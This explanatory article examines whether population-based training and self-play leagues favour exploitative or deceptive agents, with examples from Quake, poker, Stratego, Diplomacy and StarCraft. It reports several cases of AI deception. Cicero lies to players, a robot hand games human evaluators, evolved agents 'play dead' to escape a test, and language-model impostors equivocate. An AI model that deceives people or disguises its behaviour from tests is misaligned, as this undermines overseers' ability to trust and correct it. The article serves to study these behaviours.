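# Whether population-based training and self-play leagues select for exploitative strategies

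## How do population-based training and league self-play work?

Population-based training (PBT) is a machine-learning method that trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. Self-play means training an agent against itself or its own earlier versions. League self-play draws opponents from a pool, or league, of current and frozen agents, some of which may be there only to find weaknesses in the others. Researchers developed these methods largely to produce strong players of competitive games, and DeepMind used a league to train AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Copying successful agents and discarding unsuccessful ones resembles natural selection, which has produced parasites and mimics as well as cooperators. This raises the question of whether such training favours agents that exploit or deceive others.

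### Learning from reward

The agents learn by reinforcement. In the standard account, which Murphy (2025) gives in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent receives observations from an environment and responds with actions. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

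Modern policies are usually neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Each gradient update estimates which direction to change every weight to raise the expected reward, then changes them all slightly in those directions. Training repeats this process, strengthening whatever behaviour raises the reward, whether that is bluffing or sharing.

In self-play, the learner's environment includes another copy of itself. This is useful because the opponent improves along with the learner, so the learner always has an opponent at about its own level and doesn't need a teacher. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the successes of self-play.

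### The population-based training loop

Gradient updates leave some things untouched. The size of each step, for instance, is a hyperparameter: a setting that governs learning and that the engineer normally fixes beforehand. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) of DeepMind introduced PBT in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* as a way of tuning such settings while training goes on. They started a population of networks with different random weights and hyperparameters (between 10 and 80 agents in their game experiments) and ran each through the same loop:

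1. The agent trains by gradient updates with its own hyperparameters, for between one and ten million steps of play.
2. The system scores it by its average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. If the agent ranks in the bottom 20% of the population, it drops its weights and hyperparameters and copies those of an agent drawn at random from the top 20%.
4. The system perturbs the copied hyperparameters, multiplying each by 1.2 or 0.8, and training resumes.

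The 20% rule was one of several tried. In another, an agent compares itself with one randomly chosen member of the population and copies that member if a statistical test shows it is better.

PBT papers call the third step "exploit" and the fourth "explore", after the trade-off between using a known good solution and looking for a new one. An agent that "exploits" in this sense copies a better agent and doesn't take advantage of anyone. Calling the step "copying" avoids confusing the two meanings.

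A toy problem in the same paper shows why copying helps. Two workers try to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), starting from x = y = 0.9, but one worker's version of the goal ignores y and the other's ignores x. On its own, each worker drives one coordinate to zero and gets stuck at a value of about 0.4. When the weaker worker copies the better one's position every four steps and then slightly alters its own direction, the pair reach the true maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain came from the copying, and the change of direction added only a little. On a set of three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, agents trained with PBT averaged 106% of the human level, compared with 93% for the same number of agents trained without it.

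PBT thus combines learning and selection. Learning changes a single agent in response to its own rewards. Selection makes some policies more common in the population and eliminates others, but does not itself improve any policy. Gradient updates follow the reward, while copying depends on the fitness, the score the system uses to rank agents. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that the fitness can be a quantity that gradients could not optimise at all. In their translation experiments, for example, it was a standard measure of translation quality that training usually cannot optimise directly. The designer therefore sets the agents' incentives through both the reward and the fitness, and the two may conflict.

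Unlike learning, selection compares agents with one another, so an agent can improve steadily and still disappear because others improved faster. Selection also depends only on the score, not on how the agent achieved it. Jaderberg and colleagues note that the weights of agents that were merely lucky in exploring spread quickly through the population, which they count as a benefit because all the agents share in the luck. Unlike biological offspring, a copied agent inherits everything its parent learned.

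In the 2017 game tasks, each agent worked alone, so a rival could replace it but could not lower its score. When agents in a population play against one another, an agent can rise in the ranking by doing better or by making others do worse.

### Capture the Flag

The best-documented case of a population that plays against itself is a DeepMind system for the video game Quake III Arena. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues describe it in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018; published in *Science* in 2019). The agents played Capture the Flag, in which two teams each guard a flag and try to carry off the other's. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The researchers trained 30 agents together on about 450,000 two-against-two games, on maps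 that changed from game to game.

To set up a game, the system drew one agent at random and then three more, favouring those of similar skill. It measured skill by Elo rating, a system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives each side's probability of winning. Each candidate's weight in the draw followed a bell curve over the first agent's probability of beating it, centred on one half with a standard deviation of one sixth. A candidate whom the first agent would beat five times in six therefore had about 14% of the weight of an equally skilled one. The system then split the four between the teams at random, so two agents could be opponents in one game and teammates in another.

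To decide when one agent should copy another, the system periodically compared two agents from the population, using their ratings to estimate how a team of two copies of the first would fare against two copies of the second. The predicted loser took over the better agent's policy, hyperparameters and internal rewards, and each inherited value then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down. The agent then had 1,000 games to learn before the next such change. In the paper, the losing agent copies when an agent's estimated chance of winning is "less than 70%", which, taken literally, would make nearly equal agents overwrite each other. This probably means that a weaker agent copied a stronger one once the stronger had at least a 70% chance of winning, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 74 rating points between the two.

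Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because a single reward after 4,500 actions gives gradient learning too little information about which actions mattered. So each agent also received internal rewards for 13 kinds of event during the game, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other side score. The value of each event differed from agent to agent, started at random, and changed only by copying and perturbation. Jaderberg and colleagues describe two nested objectives. Gradient updates optimize the inner one, which is the agent's own sum of internal rewards, and selection optimizes the outer one, which is the probability that its team wins.

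Selection in this system therefore changed what the agents were rewarded for as well as how well they played. Early in training, picking up the opposing flag carried a large reward. Later that reward fell, the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled, and agents defended their home base more often. Gradient learning could not have changed the rewards, because it takes them as given. An agent descended from winners may thus receive a high reward for tagging even when a tag doesn't help its team. However, no lineage could evolve a reward for losing its own flag, because the designers fixed the sign of each reward at the start and scaling a reward by 20% doesn't change its sign.

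In a tournament with 40 human players, the trained agents won more often than even the strong humans. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report in *Capture the Flag*, a DeepMind account of the work, that participants also rated the agents more collaborative than their human teammates. This fits the scoring, since teams won or lost together and an agent that cost its teammate the game lowered its own rating too. The agents did have some weaknesses against opponents. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional games testers learned the agents' favourite routes and consistently won by going round them. On changing maps, the same testers won only a quarter of their games.

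Other designers have made these choices differently. In *Sample Factory*, Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained eight agents to fight duels in the game Doom. They chose the players for each match from the population at random rather than by rating. An agent's fitness was 1 if it outscored its opponent and 0 otherwise, and an agent whose win rate fell below half of the best agent's became a copy of the best. In 100 matches against an agent trained only against the game's scripted opponents, the best agent from the population won 78 and lost 3.

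### Why self-play can go round in circles

Ratings and rankings assume that agents can be ordered from weak to strong, but in many games they cannot. One example is rock-paper-scissors, scored as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. It is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain equals the other's loss. If an agent that always plays rock trains against a copy of itself, it learns to play paper. It then learns scissors by training against paper, and rock again by training against scissors. Each version beats the previous one, but the fourth version plays the same strategy as the first.

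In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) argue that self-play is flawed because it assumes transitivity, meaning that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier ones. They prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part, in which results depend only on the difference between two ratings, and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins over some are balanced by losses to others. Elo ratings capture only the transitive part. Copying successful agents does not by itself prevent cycling. In a population of mostly rock players, paper wins most and spreads until it is common enough for scissors to do well.

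The goal in such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random with equal probability. A player who does this breaks even on average against any opponent.

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, reaches this point by having each player respond to the average of everything its opponent has played so far, instead of only to the latest version as in plain self-play. If play starts with rock, paper is the best reply until it makes up more than two thirds of the record, when scissors takes over. The swings grow slower relative to the length of the record, and the average share of each move settles at a third. This can take exponentially many rounds, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). Fictitious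 self-play adapts the method to large games. It uses reinforcement learning to approximate the best reply and trains a second model to imitate the agent's own average behaviour, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016).

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) generalises the idea. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues described the method in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). An "oracle" is a procedure that returns a good reply to given opponents. PSRO keeps a pool of frozen policies and a table of how they perform against each other. It uses the table to calculate a meta-strategy, which sets the probability of drawing each policy in the pool as an opponent. It then trains a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities, adds it to the pool, updates the table and repeats the process.

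Suppose the meta-strategy is the Nash equilibrium of the table and the pool contains only rock. The first new policy is paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is to play paper, so the next policy is scissors. Once the pool has all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No reply does better than break even against that mix, so the search ends. A meta-strategy that always draws the newest frozen policy reproduces the circular sequence above, and one that draws all frozen policies equally gives fictitious play. Balduzzi and colleagues found that PSRO methods did far better than self-play in two games about dividing limited resources, where cycles are common.

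League self-play is closely related to population-based training. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used both methods for simulated eleven-a-side football in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*. In their league, a main agent trains continuously against the whole pool of opponents and most often meets those it fails to beat. An exploiter agent, which starts afresh in every generation, trains only against the newest main agent and learns to exploit its weaknesses. When the exploiter has found a weakness, a copy of it joins the pool, and the main agent has to learn to deal with it.

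Recent variants of these methods include *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), in which language models write the policies as program code, and *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026). How much the pool itself contributes is less certain than it once seemed. Murphy reports experiments from 2025 on small hidden-information versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, in which carefully tuned ordinary gradient methods produced less exploitable strategies than fictitious self-play and PSRO. Exploitability is the amount that a best-responding opponent can gain against a strategy. These games were small enough for the experimenters to compute that opponent exactly, so the result may not carry over to a game like StarCraft.

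### Games in which both sides can lose

In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a minimum expected payoff whatever the opponent does. In other games, an equilibrium can leave every player worse off than if they had all cooperated. This happens in social dilemmas, where each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The donation game is a simpler version in which a player who cooperates gives up an amount c so that the other player gains a larger amount b.

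| Your move | The other's move | Your payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Your payoff, donation game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | b |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | b − c |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −c |

Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. In the donation game, the advantage is always c. The only Nash equilibrium of a single round is therefore mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would get 3 by cooperating. A method that reliably finds equilibria will find this one. Repeated rounds allow other outcomes because players can respond to each other's past moves. Lanctot and colleagues also warn that, outside zero-sum games, training against equilibrium opponents can overfit an agent to one of several equilibria.

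### Who plays whom, what is scored, who is copied

The donation game also shows that learning and selection can favour different strategies. Suppose two agents always donate and two never do, with b = 3 and c = 1. A donor would earn 1 point more by not donating, whoever its partner is, so gradient learning pushes it towards defection. The effect of selection depends on three of the designer's choices.

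Matchmaking is one factor that determines which strategies spread. If donors play donors and non-donors play non-donors, each donor gives up 1 point, receives 3 and ends with 2, while each non-donor ends with 0. Copying the highest scorers then makes donation more common. If each donor plays a non-donor, the donor ends with −1 and the non-donor with 3, so copying the highest scorers makes donation less common.

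The choice of fitness measure also matters. Suppose donors still play donors and non-donors still play non-donors, but the system counts wins over one's partner instead of points. Every match is then a tie, so the 2 points each donor earns give it no advantage. In mixed pairs, the non-donor wins by 4 points because it gains 3 and the donor loses 1. A score based on the margin rewards the non-donor as much for each point the donor loses as for each point it gains itself.

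The last is the rule for copying. Suppose donors play only donors, non-donors play only non-donors, and success is again measured in points. Donors still earn more than non-donors. But if each agent can copy only the partner it has just played, non-donors never have a donor to copy, and the population stays as it was. If agents can copy anyone in the pool, donation takes over.

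## What makes a strategy exploitative or deceptive?

Discussions of harmful behaviour in games often conflate being exploitable, exploiting a weak opponent, free-riding on cooperators, sacrificing reward to harm a rival, and deceiving others.

A rock-paper-scissors player who always plays rock is exploitable, even if no opponent ever notices. An opponent who notices and switches to paper is exploiting that player, but can then be exploited by someone who plays scissors. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that leaving an equilibrium strategy to exploit an opponent generally opens a player to exploitation in turn.

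A free-rider benefits from other players' cooperation without contributing, as a non-donor does when it meets a donor in the donation game. Extortion strategies also depend on the other player's cooperation, and they guarantee their user a fixed larger share of the gains from a repeated game than the opponent gets. The term "exploitative strategy" covers taking advantage of either weakness or cooperation. A weak player can practise until the weakness is gone, but a donor is not playing badly in that sense and can protect itself only by donating less or choosing its partners.

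A different kind of strategy harms a rival at the expense of the agent's own score, which biologists call spite. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make a rival lose 3. Its own score falls, but it gains 2 points relative to the rival. Whether spite helps the agent depends on whether its fitness is its own score or its position relative to others.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The definition concerns behaviour, so a system can meet it whether or not it has beliefs or goals of its own. The paper describes a negotiation program at Meta that feigned interest in items it had no use for, so that it could later pretend to compromise by giving them up.

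Deception often serves exploitation, but either can occur without the other. Someone who plays paper against an opponent who favors rock is exploiting that habit without hiding anything, and a poker player may bluff just to avoid being predictable.

### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) solves a version of poker small enough to work through by hand. The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Two players each put one chip in the pot and draw a card, and nobody sees the third card. Player one then bets another chip or passes. If player one bets, player two either calls by matching the bet or folds and loses the chip already in the pot. If player one passes, player two may bet, and player one must then call or fold. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip from the other, or two if there was a bet.

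In equilibrium, player one bets the 1, the worst card, with some probability p between 0 and 1/3, and bets the 3, the best card, with probability 3p. With the 2, player one passes, then calls a bet with probability p + 1/3. Every value of p in that range is equally good. Player two has only one equilibrium strategy. With the 1, it bets a third of the time after a pass. With the 2, it calls a bet a third of the time and never bets after a pass. With the 3, it always bets or calls.

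Player one's three-to-one ratio of strong bets to bluffs means that player two, facing a bet with the 2, loses as much on average by calling as by folding. Player one was equally likely to draw the 1 or the 3 but bets the 3 three times as often, so there is a one in four chance that the bet is a bluff. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two the rest of the time, for an average loss of one chip, the same as folding.

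If player one always bets the 3 and never bets the 1, a bet proves that player one has the 3, so player two always folds and player one never wins more than one chip with the best card. If player one also bets the 1 a third of the time, player two has to call occasionally with the 2, and player one sometimes wins two chips with the 3. The table shows player one's average result in chips when it always bets the 3 and player two replies as well as possible.

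| Player one's card | Bets the 1 a third of the time | Never bets the 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | +7/6 | +1 |
| 2 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average over all deals | −1/18 | −1/9 |

Bluffing with the 1 makes no profit on that hand, because player one loses an average of one chip whether it bets or passes. The benefit comes entirely from hands where player one bets with the 3, because player two sometimes calls in case the bet is a bluff. Without bluffs, player one's overall average loss doubles.

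Player one can avoid bluffing at no cost only by also never opening with a bet when it holds the 3, which is the case p = 0. It then passes with its best card, which can draw a bet from player two. This also misleads, because it makes a strong card look weak. Player two has no such option and must bluff a third of the time.

An equilibrium bluff seems to meet the definition of deception in Park and colleagues, even though player two knows that one bet in four is a bluff and is right on average. When player one has the 1, its bet raises player two's estimate of the probability that player one has the 3 from one half to three quarters. That moves player two further from the truth, and player one profits if player two folds.

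In this calculation, bluffing follows from the hidden cards and the size of the bet, not from the presence of a population. Kuhn reports that if the bet is twice the initial stake, both players can play optimally without ever bluffing. In the standard game, any training method that finds optimal play will produce bluffing, whether it trains one agent or many.

### Three systems that did not need a league

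Pluribus, DeepNash and Cicero all learned to mislead opponents, and none of them trained in a league.

Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus to play six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned its basic strategy through self-play, without any records of human games. The training method, a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, simulates a hand and then reviews one player's decisions. For each decision, it calculates how much better or worse the other actions would have done. It adds each difference to that action's running total, called its regret, and later chooses actions with higher regret more often. Training took eight days on a single 64-core server.

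During play, Pluribus searched for improvements on this basic strategy. It worked out what it would do with every hand it might have before acting on the hand it did have. Brown and Sandholm give the same reason as in Kuhn poker, which is that opponents learn to fold if a player bets only with the best hand.

Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, and won at a rate that Brown and Sandholm describe as very high for this form of poker. Carnegie Mellon University, where the two worked, published a video of Pluribus winning a hand with what the university called a "massive bluff". However, Pluribus did not adapt to the habits of the people it played, so it deceived them without looking for any one player's weaknesses.

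Stratego players have much more to hide. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and tries to capture the other's flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind trained DeepNash to play it, again by self-play and without human games. To keep self-play from cycling between strategies, the researchers changed the reward so that an agent loses a little when it chooses an action more often than a fixed reference policy does, and gains a little when its opponent does so. With this change, learning settles at a single policy, which becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In simple two-player zero-sum games, the resulting sequence of policies provably converges to a Nash equilibrium.

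DeepNash's learning rule is based on the replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary game theory in which an action becomes more common at a rate that depends on how far it outperforms the average. DeepNash therefore involves a kind of selection, but among one agent's possible actions rather than among different agents. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) treats this approach and league training as the two main schools of recent work on self-play.

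DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against expert human players. In one match it used a Scout, a weak piece whose identity was still hidden, to chase an 8 as if the Scout were the 10, the strongest piece. The opponent brought up its Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost it to the Scout. In another match, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that looked like a bluff, and the opponent attacked with an 8 and lost it. Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" because a human observer might naturally describe the moves that way. The training's only goal was to reach an equilibrium.

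Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, can mislead people in its messages. The game's seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and they don't have to keep their promises. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), Cicero's language model learned to write messages by imitating the players of 40,408 human games. The moves come from a separate planning component that relies on self-play reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing too far from human play. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) explains that self-play alone would not have been enough, because cooperation requires predicting what people will do rather than what copies of the program would do.

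To make Cicero honest, its developers had the planner pass its intended moves to the language model, so that each message would fit what Cicero was about to do. Cicero then played 40 games against people in an online league, which was not part of its training, and scored more than twice their average.

### Did these systems learn to deceive, or do the games reward it?

Park and colleagues cite Cicero and Pluribus as evidence that AI systems have learned to deceive. Their case is strongest for Cicero, because its developers had tried to prevent it from learning to deceive. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and once England was convinced, it told Germany they were ready to attack. The agreement with Germany came first, so Park and colleagues argue that Cicero did not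 simply change its mind. On another occasion, after a ten-minute outage, Cicero told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

*We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Cicero lied but attributes the lies to the rules of Diplomacy, which usually has a single winner. A completely honest player gives its rivals information they can use against it, and a well-timed lie can decide the game. The essay also points out a gap in the honesty measures. Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, so a message could match the plan when Cicero sent it and be false a moment later.

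The two accounts are compatible, since a system can learn to deceive because the rules reward deception. Park and colleagues consider deception especially likely in games with a social element. The essay is less convincing when it infers from Cicero's success that Cicero's mix of honesty and deceit must have been nearly optimal. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, 2024) reports on two dozen games between Cicero and people, in which Cicero won through strategy but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Jonathan May, a co-author, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". People also lied more to Cicero once they recognised it as an AI.

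Some of Cicero's lies may therefore have done little to help it win. They may come from imitation, since its language model learned from people playing a game in which lying is common. The values Cicero learned through self-play covered board positions but not dialogue. The excuse about the girlfriend, in particular, sounds copied from human players.

### Language-model agents playing Among Us

*AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as Park and colleagues', concludes that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when external conditions trigger it. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, tested what language-model agents do when they have a strong incentive to deceive. They ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, each with four to eight players. Most players are crewmates, who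 win by completing tasks or by voting out every impostor. The impostors kill crewmates and win once they are as numerous as the crew. After someone finds a body, the survivors discuss who did it and vote on whether to eject a player.

Every player was a copy of the same language model, Llama 3.2, with instructions for its role. Another model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive statements into types, and its labels matched human coders' labels 86% of the time on a sample of 50 statements. Equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk that misleads without stating anything false, made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements. For example, an impostor might say it was somewhere near the scene but didn't really see what happened. Outright falsehoods made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, and the rest could not be classified.

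Deceptive statements don't seem to have helped the impostors much. The number of each type did not reliably predict who won, and the estimated effect of equivocation on the odds of winning was zero. The number of impostors mattered far more. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. Part of that correlation may arise because games with more ejections have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind.

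Milkowski and Weninger suggest that the models' earlier training explains the pattern. Training on human feedback penalises obvious falsehoods but often rewards hedging and leaving out uncertain details. If so, the agents' way of deceiving came partly from outside the game. A model stronger than Llama 3.2, which dates from 2024, might also deceive more successfully. Park and colleagues report that in Hoodwinked, a similar text game, more advanced models were better at persuading other players not to banish them.

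The Among Us agents did not learn from their games, and no agent replaced another, so the study cannot show how selection would have changed them. It does suggest that incentives alone do not make deception a winning strategy. If a training system had copied the winners, it might not have spread any of the three types of deception, since none was clearly more common among winners.

### When is the population to blame?

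Reward alone can be enough to produce deception in a single learner, without an opponent. Park and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from human approval. It was supposed to grasp a ball, but learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to be holding the ball.

An experiment can therefore show that population structure causes exploitation or deception only if it holds the game fixed and changes only the matchmaking, the scoring (the fitness measure) or the copying. Changing the payoffs within the game makes it a different game, and Kuhn's larger bet shows how much that can matter. The learning method, the starting model and the amount of training must also stay the same, or any of them could explain the difference.

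Comparisons between famous systems cannot isolate the effect of league training. AlphaStar trained in a league and, according to Park and colleagues, learned to feint, while Pluribus learned to bluff without one. This comparison does not show what the league contributed, because the two systems played different games and learned by different methods, and only AlphaStar started from human play.

An evolutionary simulation described by Park and colleagues comes closer. Researchers used a test to eliminate agents that replicated too fast, and the surviving agents had evolved to "play dead", disguising their replication rate during the test. The rule for removing agents plausibly caused this behavior, because playing dead would have been useless without the test. The deception was directed at the test rather than at other agents.

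Kuhn poker would allow a cleaner experiment. An experimenter could train one group of agents by self-play and another in a league, keep everything else the same, and count how often player two bets the 1. If both groups settle on betting it a third of the time, the league has not changed how much they bluff. If the league group bluffs half the time, its pool of opponents has made it more deceptive than the game requires, perhaps because many of those opponents fold too easily.

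## Does the AlphaStar league produce exploitative players?

The AlphaStar league produces exploitative players on purpose. Unlike the methods behind Pluribus and DeepNash, it includes agents that train specifically to exploit others. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how these exploiters train alongside the main agents, which are the ones meant for use. It is less clear whether the main agents also become exploitative or only get better at resisting exploitation.

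StarCraft II is a two-player zero-sum game in which each side gathers resources, constructs buildings and trains an army. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, and can see enemy units only when their own units are near enough. There is no cooperation to take advantage of, so exploiting an opponent means finding a weakness in its play. In a cannon rush, for example, a player builds gun towers beside the enemy base in the first minutes of the game. The plan is risky and works best against an opponent who fails to scout.

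### Twelve learners in three roles

Every agent starts as a copy of a network that learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then learn at the same time. Each race has one main agent, one main exploiter, which looks for weaknesses in the main agents, and two league exploiters, which look for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The system periodically freezes a copy of an agent and adds it to the league as a permanent opponent. Over 44 days the league grew to almost 900 players.

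| Role | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | What the agent does next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main agent (3) | 35% self-play, 50% all past players, 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Carries on and never resets |
| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents and, while it is losing badly, their older copies | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always resets to the human-imitating policy |
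| League exploiter (6) | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | Resets to the human-imitating policy with a probability of 25% |

"Forgotten opponents" are older copies of main agents that the current main agent can no longer beat. If there are no forgotten opponents or strong past exploiters, the main agent spends that 15% on self-play.

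Exploiters, like the main agents, receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no special reward for exploiting an opponent. The main agents sometimes also earn rewards for following human opening plans. Matchmaking makes the exploiters exploitative. An agent that plays only the main agents does best by learning whatever beats them, even if the same strategy would lose to everyone else.

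This league also lacks the copying step of population-based training, which gives successful agents more descendants. When an exploiter resets, what it learned survives only in a frozen copy that no longer learns. If that copy often beats the main agents, they play more games against it until they learn to beat it.

### Choosing opponents by difficulty

Fictitious self-play draws all past players equally often, which wastes many games on opponents that the learner almost always beats. Vinyals and colleagues replaced it with prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which takes the learner's results into account. If x_B is the learner's estimated probability of beating a frozen player B, the probability of drawing B is

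f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C),

where the sum runs over all the candidates C and f is a weighting function. The default is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which gives the most games to the opponents that beat the learner most often. A larger p makes this preference stronger. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), is largest at x = 1/2 and so favours opponents at the learner's own level. Main exploiters use it, as do struggling main agents, because games against much stronger opponents teach them little.

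Suppose a learner wins 90% of its games against one opponent, 50% against another and 20% against a third. With p = 2, the weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by that total gives the shares in the third column.

| Learner's win rate | Share of games, uniform | Share with (1 − x)² | Share with x(1 − x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
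| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

### The average and the worst case

When opponents are sampled uniformly from the pool, training maximises the learner's average win rate against them, so an extra win against a weak player counts as much as an extra win against a strong one.

| Style | First opponent | Second opponent | Third opponent | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
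| Current | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Tougher on the weak | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| More solid | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

The style that does better against weak opponents has the better average, although it nearly always loses to the third opponent, while the solid style has the better worst case.

PFSP with the default weighting comes close to maximising the worst case. Each gradient update raises the learner's win rate against the opponents it has drawn. If it draws opponent i in proportion to (1 − x_i)^p, its updates on average follow the sum of (1 − x_i)^p ∇x_i, where ∇x_i is the direction that raises x_i fastest. Apart from a scale factor, that is the direction that most quickly reduces

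Σ_i (1 − x_i)^(p+1),

which is the sum of the learner's failure rates, each raised to the power p + 1. With p = 2, this sum is 0.64 for the current style, 0.88 for the one that is tougher on the weak and 0.43 for the solid one, so training favours the solid style. As p grows, the largest failure rate dominates the sum, and reducing the sum comes to the same thing as raising the worst win rate. With p = 0, every opponent has the same weight and the method is back to maximising the average.

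The choice between uniform sampling and prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) matters most when a dangerous opponent is rare. Suppose the league has 100 frozen players, and the learner beats 99 of them 95% of the time but beats one exploiter only 20% of the time. Uniform sampling gives the exploiter 1% of the games, so the learner can keep losing to it with almost no effect on its average win rate. PFSP with p = 2 gives the exploiter 72% of the games. Vinyals and colleagues make the same argument for their default weighting, and warn that pursuing the average win rate can produce policies that are easy to exploit.

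In a two-player zero-sum game like StarCraft, an equilibrium strategy does as well as possible against the most dangerous possible opponent. Such a strategy may well include bluffs, but it is not specifically aimed at punishing weak play. The default weighting therefore pushes main agents away from exploiting weak opponents, but only approximately, because the most dangerous opponent in the league may be much less dangerous than the most dangerous one possible.

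### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the design in a smaller setup with one map and only Protoss players. They first compared leagues with different members, using two measures. Elo rates the main agents against a fixed set of test opponents. Relative population performance compares whole leagues. Each league picks its best mixture of players, given that the other does the same, and the score is the expected result.

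| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters added | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters added as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Adding exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league as a whole harder to exploit. Part of the gain may have come simply from having more agents, and so more varied opponents. A league with the same number of extra main agents instead of exploiters would have been a useful control.

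A second test kept only main agents and changed how they met.

| Matchmaking | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced strong agents that had forgotten how to beat some of their own earlier versions. Agents trained with the mixture were still strong and lost to their earlier versions much less often. On this worst-case measure, PFSP was only one point better than uniform sampling. It also had a higher Elo, though, and Vinyals and colleagues report that it gave a less exploitable solution. Since these leagues had no exploiters, they may have contained few of the rare, dangerous strategies that PFSP should help most with.

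A more recent test suggests that PFSP can help an agent win without making it clearly harder to exploit. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) compared four training methods on a simple fighting game. Agents trained with PFSP, using past versions but no exploiters, outperformed the agents from every other method. The researchers then trained new opponents to beat each agent and found no significant difference in exploitability between PFSP and ordinary policy-gradient self-play. They tuned the methods only lightly and ran each five times, so this is weak evidence about which method is best.

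### Why did the main exploiters get worse?

As the AlphaStar league went on, its main exploiters became less successful. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. The main agents also did steadily better against 17 held-out opponents that followed particular human strategies, such as a cannon rush.

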